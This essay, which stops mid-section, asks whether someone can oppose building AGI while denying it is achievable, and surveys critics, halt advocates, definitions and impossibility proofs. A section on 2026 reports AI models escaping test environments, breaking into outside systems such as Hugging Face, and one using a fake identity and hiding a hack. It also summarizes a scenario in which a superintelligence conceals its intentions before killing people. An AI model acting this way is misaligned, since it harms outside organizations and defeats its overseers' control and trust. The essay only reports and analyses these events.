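# Whether One Can Oppose Building AGI While Denying That It Is Achievable

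## The two camps and the demand they share

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Some of the best-funded companies in the world are trying to build it, and some of their critics say both that nobody can build AGI and that nobody should.

The claims that nobody can build AGI and that nobody should are compatible, because the first is about what is possible and the second is about how people ought to behave. Someone who is certain that time travel is impossible could support a law against time machines without contradicting themselves, though they would have no obvious reason to want one. Opposing AGI may have a point even for someone who thinks it is impossible, because a company's failed attempt can take years and consume billions of dollars and a lot of electricity that others could have used.

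The puzzle matters in practice because a second group makes nearly the same demand for the opposite reason. They want AGI development stopped because they expect it to succeed.

### AGI and superintelligence

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the best-known definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes this definition alongside two statements that fit poorly with it. In a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, the test for AGI was whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". The technology site Tech Trenches reported that the charter wording still stood in September 2026, and described the Microsoft figure as a threshold for payouts, not capability.

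*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls the term "nebulous" and defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of cognitive skill. It takes ten broad abilities from a standard psychological model of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a weight of 10%. AI systems take adapted versions of the tests that psychologists use on people, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. A system can do very well at mathematics and still fall short, because the definition requires all ten abilities. The co-authors evidently agree on this meaning even though they disagree about the prospects for AGI. They include Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, who both warn that advanced AI could escape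 human control, and Gary Marcus, who has spent years disputing the industry's claims.

Most disputes about AGI start without an agreed definition, and the choice of definition changes the answer. For example, a company might earn $100 billion from a system that cannot remember yesterday's conversation, but very little from one that equalled an educated adult on every test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) sorts the definitions in use into families and shows that whether a given system counts as AGI depends on the family one picks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most of the popular definitions, arguing in part that human thinking is not general either, so "general" cannot mean resembling a human.

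Superintelligence, a stronger notion than AGI, is AI that far outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately separate the two by measuring AGI against one educated adult, not against the combined knowledge and skill of all educated adults. Most bans proposed since 2025 have targeted superintelligence, so a person can consistently think that AGI is already here, or nearly so, and still doubt that anyone will ever build what legislators want to prohibit.

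### The AI-ethics critics

AI-ethics critics are researchers and writers who focus on present harms, labour, power and accountability. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) lists their usual subjects as biased systems, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and the energy that models consume. Olle Häggström, a mathematician, places himself mostly on the other side, among people worried about AI catastrophe, so his account of the quarrel between the two camps may reflect that position.

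Two of the most outspoken skeptics, Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, hold that AGI "lacks a precise meaning" and refers to no technology that is about to appear. They argue that talk of it still does damage because it lets powerful people present a program that predicts words as a remedy for homelessness or disease. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has dismissed worries about AI's carbon emissions because he says AGI will solve climate change. Hanna and Bender also think the promise of AGI helps companies collect public money and avoid regulation, and they point to the ten-year freeze on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later struck out. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* also treats the promise of AGI as central to the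 companies' pitch to investors. The headline on an extract from Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* sums up the puzzle: *Foolhardy at best and deceptive and dangerous at worst*.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, belongs to the same group. In 2024, she and the philosopher Émile P. Torres traced the wish to build AGI to seven interlocking ideologies, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*. Meredith Whittaker, another prominent critic, has called the risk of human extinction from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story".

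These people agree less about what they want than about what they dislike. Hanna and Bender don't call for a law against AGI in their article. They end by advising readers to ask anyone who invokes the promise or threat of AGI which social problems that person wants to paper over. In this camp, "nobody should build AGI" usually means that companies should stop pursuing it, governments should stop funding the pursuit, and regulators should deal with the products already on sale.

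### The halt advocates

Halt advocates want AGI or superintelligence stopped because they think that companies can build it and that it would be dangerous. Häggström gives three premises for this view. The first is that it is possible to build a machine vastly superior to humans in the abilities that matter for taking over the world. The second is that developers can do so in the not-too-distant future. The third is that unless they take great care over the machine's goals, it may pursue its own aims at the expense of human welfare. The problem of giving such a machine the right goals is called alignment, and Häggström reports that nobody has yet presented a convincing plan for solving it.

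In this camp, Hanna and Bender single out Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has argued for years that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont joined more recently, announcing in September 2026 that he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called the replacement of humans by a smarter digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, though he added that people urgently need to confront those now.

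Yudkowsky's case for stopping superintelligence requires that it be possible. Bender already thinks AGI is a fantasy, and her complaints about money, energy and accountability do not depend on its ever arriving.

Plenty of people fit neither description. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, calls AGI a myth, as the critics do, but *The Myth of AGI* sets out to expose fallacies in the doom scenarios and does not argue for a halt. Paul Barrett, who writes on technology policy, sees the apocalyptic talk of AI executives as a way to delay regulation. Yet in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (2026) he calls for immediate regulation, partly to prepare for "drastic pull-the-plug options" in case they prove necessary. Some people who take the danger seriously run the companies building the technology.

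### From quarrel to similar slogans

In 2023 the two camps were mostly rivals. That spring researchers published two open letters on the dangers of advanced AI, and critics complained that such talk "sucks all the oxygen out of the room", as Häggström quotes them. He found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp, though he had expected them from both. It is doubtful that the critics' complaint was right. One early study he cites found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially over the rest of 2023. In another, people who first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for tackling ethics problems. Häggström calls neither study conclusive, and many other things changed that year.

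The two sides then moved towards each other without giving up their premises. Safety researchers' estimates of the time left before a decisive breakthrough shrank from decades to, often, less than ten years. With no alignment plan, many concluded that research would not be enough and that somebody had to slow development. The critics turned from particular products to AGI, the goal that the companies had begun to proclaim. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment firm SoftBank, told President Trump to expect AGI within his term. Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research* opened with that promise and then presented the views of Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Eryk Salvaggio and Margaret Mitchell, who argue that the field should stop treating AGI as its guiding aim. In September 2026 the media scholar Dave Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the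 Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", a sentence that could have come from either camp.

### July to September 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 brought the argument to a wider public. In late July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for data that would help them complete the test. Within days Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to three outside organizations' systems during testing, CBS News reported in *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*. The UK's AI Security Institute then described how Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tricked people with a fake identity, hacked into a system and tried to conceal it. Meta also had a case, and in September Anthropic found a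 fourth of its own, according to Muncaster (2026) in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

Observers disagreed about how alarming this was. ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) points out that only the first OpenAI case involved an escape from a closed test; in the others, the developers had given the model internet access, deliberately or by mistake. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety wondered what such models could do to a rural hospital or an energy grid. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, thought the systems had exploited a flaw in a badly secured test to pursue an assigned task, which he found worrying "but not in a science fiction-y way". Both readings support tighter control of AI testing without requiring a view about AGI.

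On September 6 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, greeted OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "AGI has arrived". His post, which the Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026) prints in full, also mentions the number of Nvidia processors used to train the model. Huang had made a similar announcement in March, then told investors in August that the milestone was senseless, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* recalls. Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, but Tech Trenches objected that OpenAI's launch materials did not show how it met the charter's definition of AGI. If Huang is right under some definition, then under that definition "nobody can build AGI" is already false and "nobody should" comes too late. The critics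 did not accept Huang's claim. Monroe (2026), in *The AGI Inquisition*, called AGI a marketing term and reported that Gebru, Bender and the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij were facing more online attacks.

Two days after Huang's post, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans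 within a decade above 10%. Coxon denied that the warning was a "marketing stunt", which is how sceptics had interpreted earlier industry warnings. The journalist Alex Shultz wanted harder evidence of what Coxon had seen inside Anthropic. But in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down* (2026), Shultz, who is generally sceptical about AI, also admits to wavering after AI helped solve a famous mathematical problem that week.

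On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in showed what a more capable swarm of agents might do. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. He also writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside the companies, followed by agreements among firms in democratic countries and then between governments. This falls short of what the halt advocates want, and it did not satisfy the critics either. Barrett replied that if Amodei believed what he wrote, he could slow down his own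 company, and Karpf asked why the industry should police itself at all.

### The questions inside the puzzle

"Nobody can build it and nobody should" runs together several questions that a person can answer separately:

- What does someone deny who says that AGI is impossible? The target might be the concept, the present methods, or any machine whatever.
- How good are the arguments that nobody can build AGI, and how many researchers believe them?
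- Can it make sense to forbid something that cannot happen?
- What damage does the attempt do if it never succeeds?
- Are there reasons to reject AGI as a goal that would hold even if companies could reach it?
- Should someone who thinks AGI extremely unlikely support a ban anyway, as a cheap precaution?
- Does demanding a ban spread the belief that AGI is close, and so help the companies that sell it?
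- How far can people who disagree about all this stand behind one demand before they have to settle what it covers?

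## What doubters of AGI are denying

People who call AGI a myth may mean any of four things. They may think that the term has no definite meaning, that no machine could ever match people in every area, that such a machine is far off or needs methods other than today's, or that it may well come but will do no catastrophic harm. Speakers often switch between these claims within a few sentences, although each has different consequences for a ban. The last row of the table gives a claim that sounds like doubt about AGI but comes from people who fear it, which is that AGI can be built but can't be made safe.

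| Claim | What would refute it | What it implies for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| "AGI" names nothing definite | A definition that all sides accept, with tests that agree on which systems meet it | Lawmakers would first have to say what they are banning |
| No machine could be an AGI | A machine that meets a definition the doubter accepted in advance | A ban would prevent no machine, though it could still stop the attempt |
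| Not soon, or not with language models | AGI by the stated date, or a language model that reaches it | A ban is less urgent, or should cover other methods |
| AGI may come but will not be catastrophic | A catastrophe, or signs that safeguards fail against capable systems | Ordinary regulation is enough |
| AGI is possible but safe AGI is not | A method of control that works on systems smarter than people | Nobody should build it |

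### Doubts about the concept

Some critics object to the term "artificial intelligence" as well as to "AGI". In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) writes that the field's name "does not refer to a coherent set of technologies and it never has". The computer scientist John McCarthy coined the term for a grant proposal, to cover projects ranging from programming languages to artificial neurons. People now apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech and match photographs of faces. Bender thinks that selling these under one name creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn flexibly.

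The word "general" causes more confusion because researchers use it in several ways. They may mean only that a system works on data its developers held back from training, or that engineers can train one type of algorithm on many kinds of data, even if each trained system remains a specialist. Or they may mean an algorithm that learns as flexibly as a person does. Bender's complaint is about the third meaning. She argues that researchers have treated very large datasets, or a long list of subtasks, as a stand-in for flexible learning, and then announced progress on "visual understanding" or "natural language understanding" that their tests could not support.

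Hanna and Bender add that "AGI" is now used to suggest awesome power, as "AI" was before marketing weakened the term. They mention that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) defend a milder view in *Unsocial Intelligence*. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, the philosophers' term for one that, like "healthy", both describes and evaluates. Anyone who defines intelligence or AGI has to decide which behaviour is worth having. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, so it leaves out whatever nobody pays for. Mustafa Suleyman, now head of AI at Microsoft, and the writer Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether a system could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, proposed testing whether a machine could walk into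 an average American home and make coffee. A trading program might pass Suleyman and Bhaskar's test but be unable to make coffee.

Even researchers who want a neutral yardstick end up making such choices, according to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. *Levels of AGI* (2023), an influential framework, was meant to give people a common language for comparing systems, but it leaves out physical tasks without explaining why and rejects purely economic definitions because people value other things too. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard disagreement over these choices as legitimate, rather than a flaw, and want more people to have a say in it. They also warn that AGI's sceptics risk treating their target as "more homogenous and congruent than it actually is".

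The warning is fair, because saying that AGI has no agreed meaning is different from saying that it has no meaning. Hardly anyone disputes the first claim, but some individual definitions, such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, are quite precise. The lack of agreement also doesn't show that nobody can build AGI. People disagree about how much money makes a person rich, but they agree that billionaires are rich.

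Scott Alexander offers a more direct challenge. He is a psychiatrist and blogger who expects AI to surpass people and puts the chance that it wipes them out at between one in five and one in three. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) notes that people who do well on one type of mental test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call the shared factor *g*, and researchers have reported similar patterns in rats and primates. Alexander sees the same pattern across generations of AI models, where the models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without specific training in those skills. If abilities rise together like this, "general ability" at least describes a pattern in the data.

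Critics have long objected to the human version of this argument, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues apply the objection to machines. A single underlying cause could explain a correlation among test scores, but so could many other arrangements. For AI models, an obvious alternative is that developers usually give a newer model more data, more computing power and more training of every kind. So Alexander's evidence does not show that the machine contains one thing called intelligence. The correlation might still be enough for a lawmaker. If a system that is good at many tasks will probably be good at the next one, that is a reason to watch it closely, whatever the cause.

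The conceptual critics can also say what they oppose without using the term "AGI". *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026) criticizes the systems on sale, the companies behind them and the governments those companies influence. It calls the search for "responsible" uses an "untenable middle ground". A person can hold this view and still think that a law against AGI would target only a slogan.

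### The denial that any machine could do it

Someone who thinks AGI is impossible accepts that the term means something but holds that no machine could fit it. Of the doubts about AGI, only this one, if correct, means that AGI will never arrive.

Bender comes close to this position. McCarthy's grant proposal rested on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Bender calls the idea that intelligence is computable at all an "unfounded assumption", which is weaker than calling it false. She draws on the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues, who reject what they call makeism, the belief that engineers can recreate human thought on a computer and that doing so would explain it. Van Rooij's group has also published a mathematical argument that one route to human-like AI is intractable. The group still wants cognitive scientists to use computer models,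 as long as nobody confuses the model with the mind.

### The denial that it is near, or that language models will get there

Gary Marcus's doubts about AGI concern the schedule and the method, though he is often quoted alongside people who think it impossible. In December 2026 he told a technology conference in Dubai that nobody would reach AGI in 2027, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. He said that current systems lack reliability and deep understanding. He also compared the industry's thin profit margins to those of airlines and said that about 90% of companies investing in AI were getting no return.

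The financial point has become the larger part of his case. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) cites a report that a single family of models, Claude 5.5, cost $10 billion to develop. He accepts that language models may be getting more reliable, but thinks "they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested". Even if he is right, that is little evidence about AGI. His own comparison to airlines shows this, since their margins are thin even though their planes fly. If investors lost patience, AGI might be delayed for lack of money even if the method was sound.

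Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, has doubts that are more about the method. He has argued for years that a system trained mainly to predict text will not reach human-level intelligence, because it lacks a working model of the physical world. In 2022 he proposed a different design built around such a model. He also questions the concept of AGI in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a paper he co-wrote.

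Doubts like these give only weak support to the view that there is nothing to ban. If AGI does not arrive in 2027, it could still arrive in 2030, and an international agreement could easily take several years to negotiate. If LeCun is right about language models, a law that limited only their training would miss the systems most likely to matter, which would be a reason to word the law differently.

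### Pinker's changing denial

One doubt about AGI can easily turn into another, as it does in an interview with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023). Asked whether OpenAI's goal of building AGI was advisable or even possible, Pinker replied, "I think it's incoherent," and said the same of a "general machine". He added that people can imagine Superman's powers, "but that doesn't mean they're physically realizable". He then predicted that machines would "probably always" beat people at some tasks and lose to them at others.

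He claimed in a few sentences that the idea of AGI makes no sense, that physics may rule it out, and that it probably won't happen. These claims don't support one another. Superman's ability to fly is a coherent idea, and everyone can be sure no human body could do it because they understand what it means. If AGI were incoherent, there would be nothing for physics to rule out, and no one could give it a probability.

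What counts as evidence against Pinker depends on which claim he is making. In the same interview he described asking ChatGPT whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., was alive at noon. The program replied that nobody had specified this. The example was good evidence about what machines could do in 2023, but neither it nor the success of later models on such questions has any bearing on whether the idea of AGI makes sense.

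Alexander treats Pinker's remarks as forecasts and judges that they failed. He recalls a debate in 2022 about a language model that could not count the trophies on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would avoid such mistakes, and they did. But he is less than fair to Pinker when he quotes him as saying "I doubt it will improve exponentially" and leaves out the end of the sentence, "but it will improve". Pinker did not expect progress to stop, and he also told the Gazette that there would be fewer blunders as human feedback improved the systems.

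Alexander argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human beings. He concedes that progress will level off eventually, but sees "no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point", such as just below human level. This is a good reply to anyone who is sure that machines will stop short of people, but it doesn't prove that they won't, because if we don't know where progress will level off, we can't rule out a point below human level. Even a great deal of progress might not refute Pinker's prediction that machines will always be better than people at some things and worse at others, since he has not said which tasks will remain out of reach.

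### The denial that it would be a catastrophe

By 2026, Pinker and Alexander's argument had moved to the dangers of AI. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate in September, but Pinker declined, calling staged debates a spectator sport. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) writes that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous". His first example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns human bodies into raw material to carry out its instruction to make paperclips.

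In November, Pinker (2026) criticized Alexander's own scenario. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI hides its intentions until people believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because humans are in its way. Pinker points out that the forecasters had named 2027, then six weeks away, as the most likely year, though he adds that their median estimates were somewhat later.

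One of Pinker's main arguments, in a passage that Alexander quotes, is that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a chemist would still have to wait for the reaction to finish. Alexander replies that his own argument does not require omniscience, only an AI that is more intelligent than people in the everyday sense. Pinker's point seems to be a better reason to expect a slower takeover than to rule one out, since humans also learn only by observation and experiment, and they came to dominate every other large animal.

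Pinker has also attacked the form of the argument for doom. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him accusing its proponents of "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Each added assumption can make the conclusion less likely. Suppose that extinction requires five things to happen, and that each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If each has a 30% chance instead, the total falls to about a quarter of 1%. Depending on the probabilities, which nobody knows how to measure, the objection can reduce the danger to very little or leave it near the bottom of Alexander's range. The calculation also covers only one chain of events. If several chains could end in disaster, the total risk is higher than the risk from any one of them.

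Another dispute is about motive. Shermer (2026) raises it in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, a podcast interview with Pinker, by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard answer in 2012, which is that a machine could seek power without desiring it for its own sake, because money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. Whether real systems will reason this way is an empirical question, and the behaviour of present models provides some evidence.

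Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written in Rand's voice, identifies another disagreement. Pinker is reassured because AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over control voluntarily. Pinker's reassurance holds only if people are willing to cut off a machine that is making them rich and curing their diseases, and *AI 2027* describes a world in which they see no reason to.

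Robbins also notes that the two men hold similar views on policy. By her account, both consider AI dangerous, both want regulation and neither wants a ban now, although Alexander thinks people may have to permanently forbid minds smarter than their own if alignment research fails. Pinker evidently worries about the companies, since he signed a statement in November calling Anthropic unsafe. Someone who denies the catastrophe can support quite strict rules but lacks the usual reason for a complete halt.

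Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position without sharing Pinker's doubts about the technology. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject treating AI as "akin to a separate species". When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people that summer, some readers took the disappointment as support for the essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that those readers might not have understood the thesis, which had never depended on models being weak.

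Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and institutions change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms how regulators test for safety. They think company executives overlook such bottlenecks when they promise a century of progress in a few years. They are surprised that some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake by relying on slower AI development as the main protection against its dangers.

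Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing things down "can buy valuable time". But they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and would put most of the effort into resilience, meaning a society that can withstand attacks and accidents. Their reasoning has a gap. Bottlenecks hold back hospitals and government departments, which have to approve a new tool, pay for it and train their staff, but they do much less to hold back a criminal or a system that has escaped from a test. No institution had to adopt the OpenAI models before they broke into Hugging Face in July. Resilience partly addresses this problem, provided that defences can improve as quickly as attacks.

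It is also hard to say what would persuade someone who denies the danger. A catastrophe would prove the danger too late to be useful, so the evidence has to come from smaller failures. The break-ins of 2026 count against the idea that ordinary precautions will work, even if they came nowhere near threatening humanity.

### The claim that only safe AGI is impossible

People who think safe AGI is a fantasy usually believe that AGI itself is achievable. In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, written before GPT-5 was released, Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar of philosophy and neuroscience, argues that safe AGI is a fantasy. Hunt expects AGI quite soon and thinks it will rapidly build something far more intelligent than itself.

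The argument draws on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who holds that nobody can fully understand or predict even today's systems. Any method of control will therefore work only with some probability. Hunt adds that a superintelligence would find and exploit any remaining weakness, however small, so a method that probably works is no better than one that fails. Hunt concludes that safety research does harm, because it encourages companies to carry on, believing somebody will find a solution in time. Hunt wants a worldwide pause on the largest models.

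Yampolskiy does not go so far. He told Hunt that research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to 2%, which he thought could be better than nothing. Hunt estimated a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, said that nothing in the real world is perfect and that a solution has to be "good enough".

Hunt and Pinker disagree over whether a lack of guarantees means a lack of safety. For most technologies it doesn't. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner will not crash, and people board them anyway. Hunt would have to answer that an airliner, unlike a superintelligence, does not search for faults in its own design to use against its passengers. That answer depends on a very strong belief about what AI will become, stronger than many halt advocates need. If Pinker is right that intelligence is always limited to certain problems,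 a superintelligence might miss a safeguard's weak point, so a good safeguard would be worth having. A halt advocate can make the more modest claim that nobody should build such a system until somebody knows how to control it.

### What the results of 2026 change

Two sets of results from 2026 test these doubts. One comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules and goal the player has to work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* in March, people could solve every puzzle and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that ARC Prize verified the 100% score.

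The other set comes from mathematics. Alexander mentions in his letter that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. In November the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. They had a version of the proof in Lean, a computer language that allows a program to check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten this version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

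These results count most strongly against doubts about the method. Critics commonly argued that language models could only recombine what they had seen and would fail at anything new. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzles designed to be unfamiliar, and nobody had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to copy. Anyone who still holds, as Marcus does, that these systems lack deep understanding should say what the systems will fail to do as a result.

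His complaint about reliability has held up better. Lean rejects faulty proofs, so a model that is wrong a thousand times and right once can still prove a theorem. A doctor or an accountant has no such checker. Kapoor and colleagues similarly describe a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified answers and open-ended ones. They had AI agents do open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. That is a sensible reason to doubt that success in mathematics predicts success in everything else. But Kapoor and colleagues call the results preliminary and plan to repeat the test with better models, so doubters may not be able to rely on them for long.

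Some arguments that no machine could ever be an AGI have held up better than others. Some people pointed to a list of things that computers could not do, and that list has become much shorter. Others rely on a mathematical or philosophical argument that applies to any computer. No test score can contradict them as long as people dispute whether AGI has arrived, but they have to explain why machines could do everything they have done so far and still never become an AGI.

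The results bear less directly on the danger. They make it more plausible that companies can build a system with superhuman abilities, which advocates of a halt must establish first, but they do not show what such a system would try to do. Mathematics is also a poor test of Pinker's claim that intelligence depends on observation and experiment, because it is the one science that needs neither. Narayanan and Kapoor expected capabilities to rise, so they have no reason to change their view. An economy or a government that changed as fast as the test scores did would count against it.

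The conceptual criticism is the least affected, because a test score cannot settle what a word ought to mean. The ARC-AGI-3 scores even illustrate the criticism, since whether Astra got 70% or 100% depends on whether people decide to count the software around the model as part of the system. The dispute over Jensen Huang's announcement in September was of the same kind.

One part of Bender's case, however, is an empirical claim about how the machines work, and it has weakened. She writes that the technologies sold as AI are separate systems and that "they are all purpose-built". This is true of a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but it is hard to maintain about a language model that translates, writes software and proves theorems.

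Such results do not undermine the rest of the conceptual criticism, but that criticism supports less than its holders sometimes suggest. If no discovery about what AI can do counts against the view that "AGI" is badly defined, then that view gives no reason to expect AI to stop improving. It does give lawmakers a good reason to leave the word "AGI" out of a statute and name abilities, uses or amounts of computing power instead. Anyone who wants to assure lawmakers that nobody can build what halt advocates fear will also need an argument about the limits of what machines can do.

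## Arguments that AGI cannot be built at all

Two groups of researchers have tried to show mathematically that nobody can build AGI. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, argues that no practical method can learn to behave like a human being from examples of human behaviour. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), by the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, argues that the brain is too complex to describe mathematically in enough detail to copy it. For anyone who accepts either argument, a ban on AGI would forbid something impossible.

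### Dr. Ingenia's learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues grant that thinking is a form of computation, which many critics of AI deny. They therefore accept that some program could, in principle, behave as people do. But they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle, and they doubt that anyone could find such a program.

To make the question precise, they imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any machine-learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. If the task is too hard for Ingenia, the argument goes, it must also be too hard for real companies, which train their models on messy text from the internet.

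Each situation *s* is a string of *n* zeros and ones, so a larger *n* means more complicated situations. A behaviour is another such string. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* contains the ones that a person might show in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed limit *K*, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by guessing. Suppose there are 1,000 possible responses to a situation, and people might give any of 10 of them. Guessing would succeed 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to beat that by the margin *ε*(*n*). The margin may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Ingenia may also fail on most attempts, as long as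 the probability of success obeys the same rule.

This standard is very low. A program that responded like a person 2% of the time could meet it, though nobody would mistake the program for a person.

### The proof

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. To prove that Ingenia's problem is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues compare it with an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A player receives a stream of yes-or-no questions with their answers. The player knows that either some short, fast program answers every question correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than flipping a coin, and has to say which is true.

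This sounds easy, because perfection and guesswork are so far apart. But the computer scientist Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, had proved that it is hard. The rest of the proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for learning human-like behaviour.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle. Treat its questions as situations and its answers as behaviours, set *K* to the puzzle's length limit, and let Ingenia's method learn from the stream.
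3. Test the resulting program on new questions. Repeat the whole process many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin flip, a perfect program must exist, because otherwise no program of that length could have done so. If it doesn't, answer that there is no perfect program.
5. Each step is fast, so Ingenia's method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But that puzzle is intractable, so Ingenia cannot have such a method.

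### The complexity assumption

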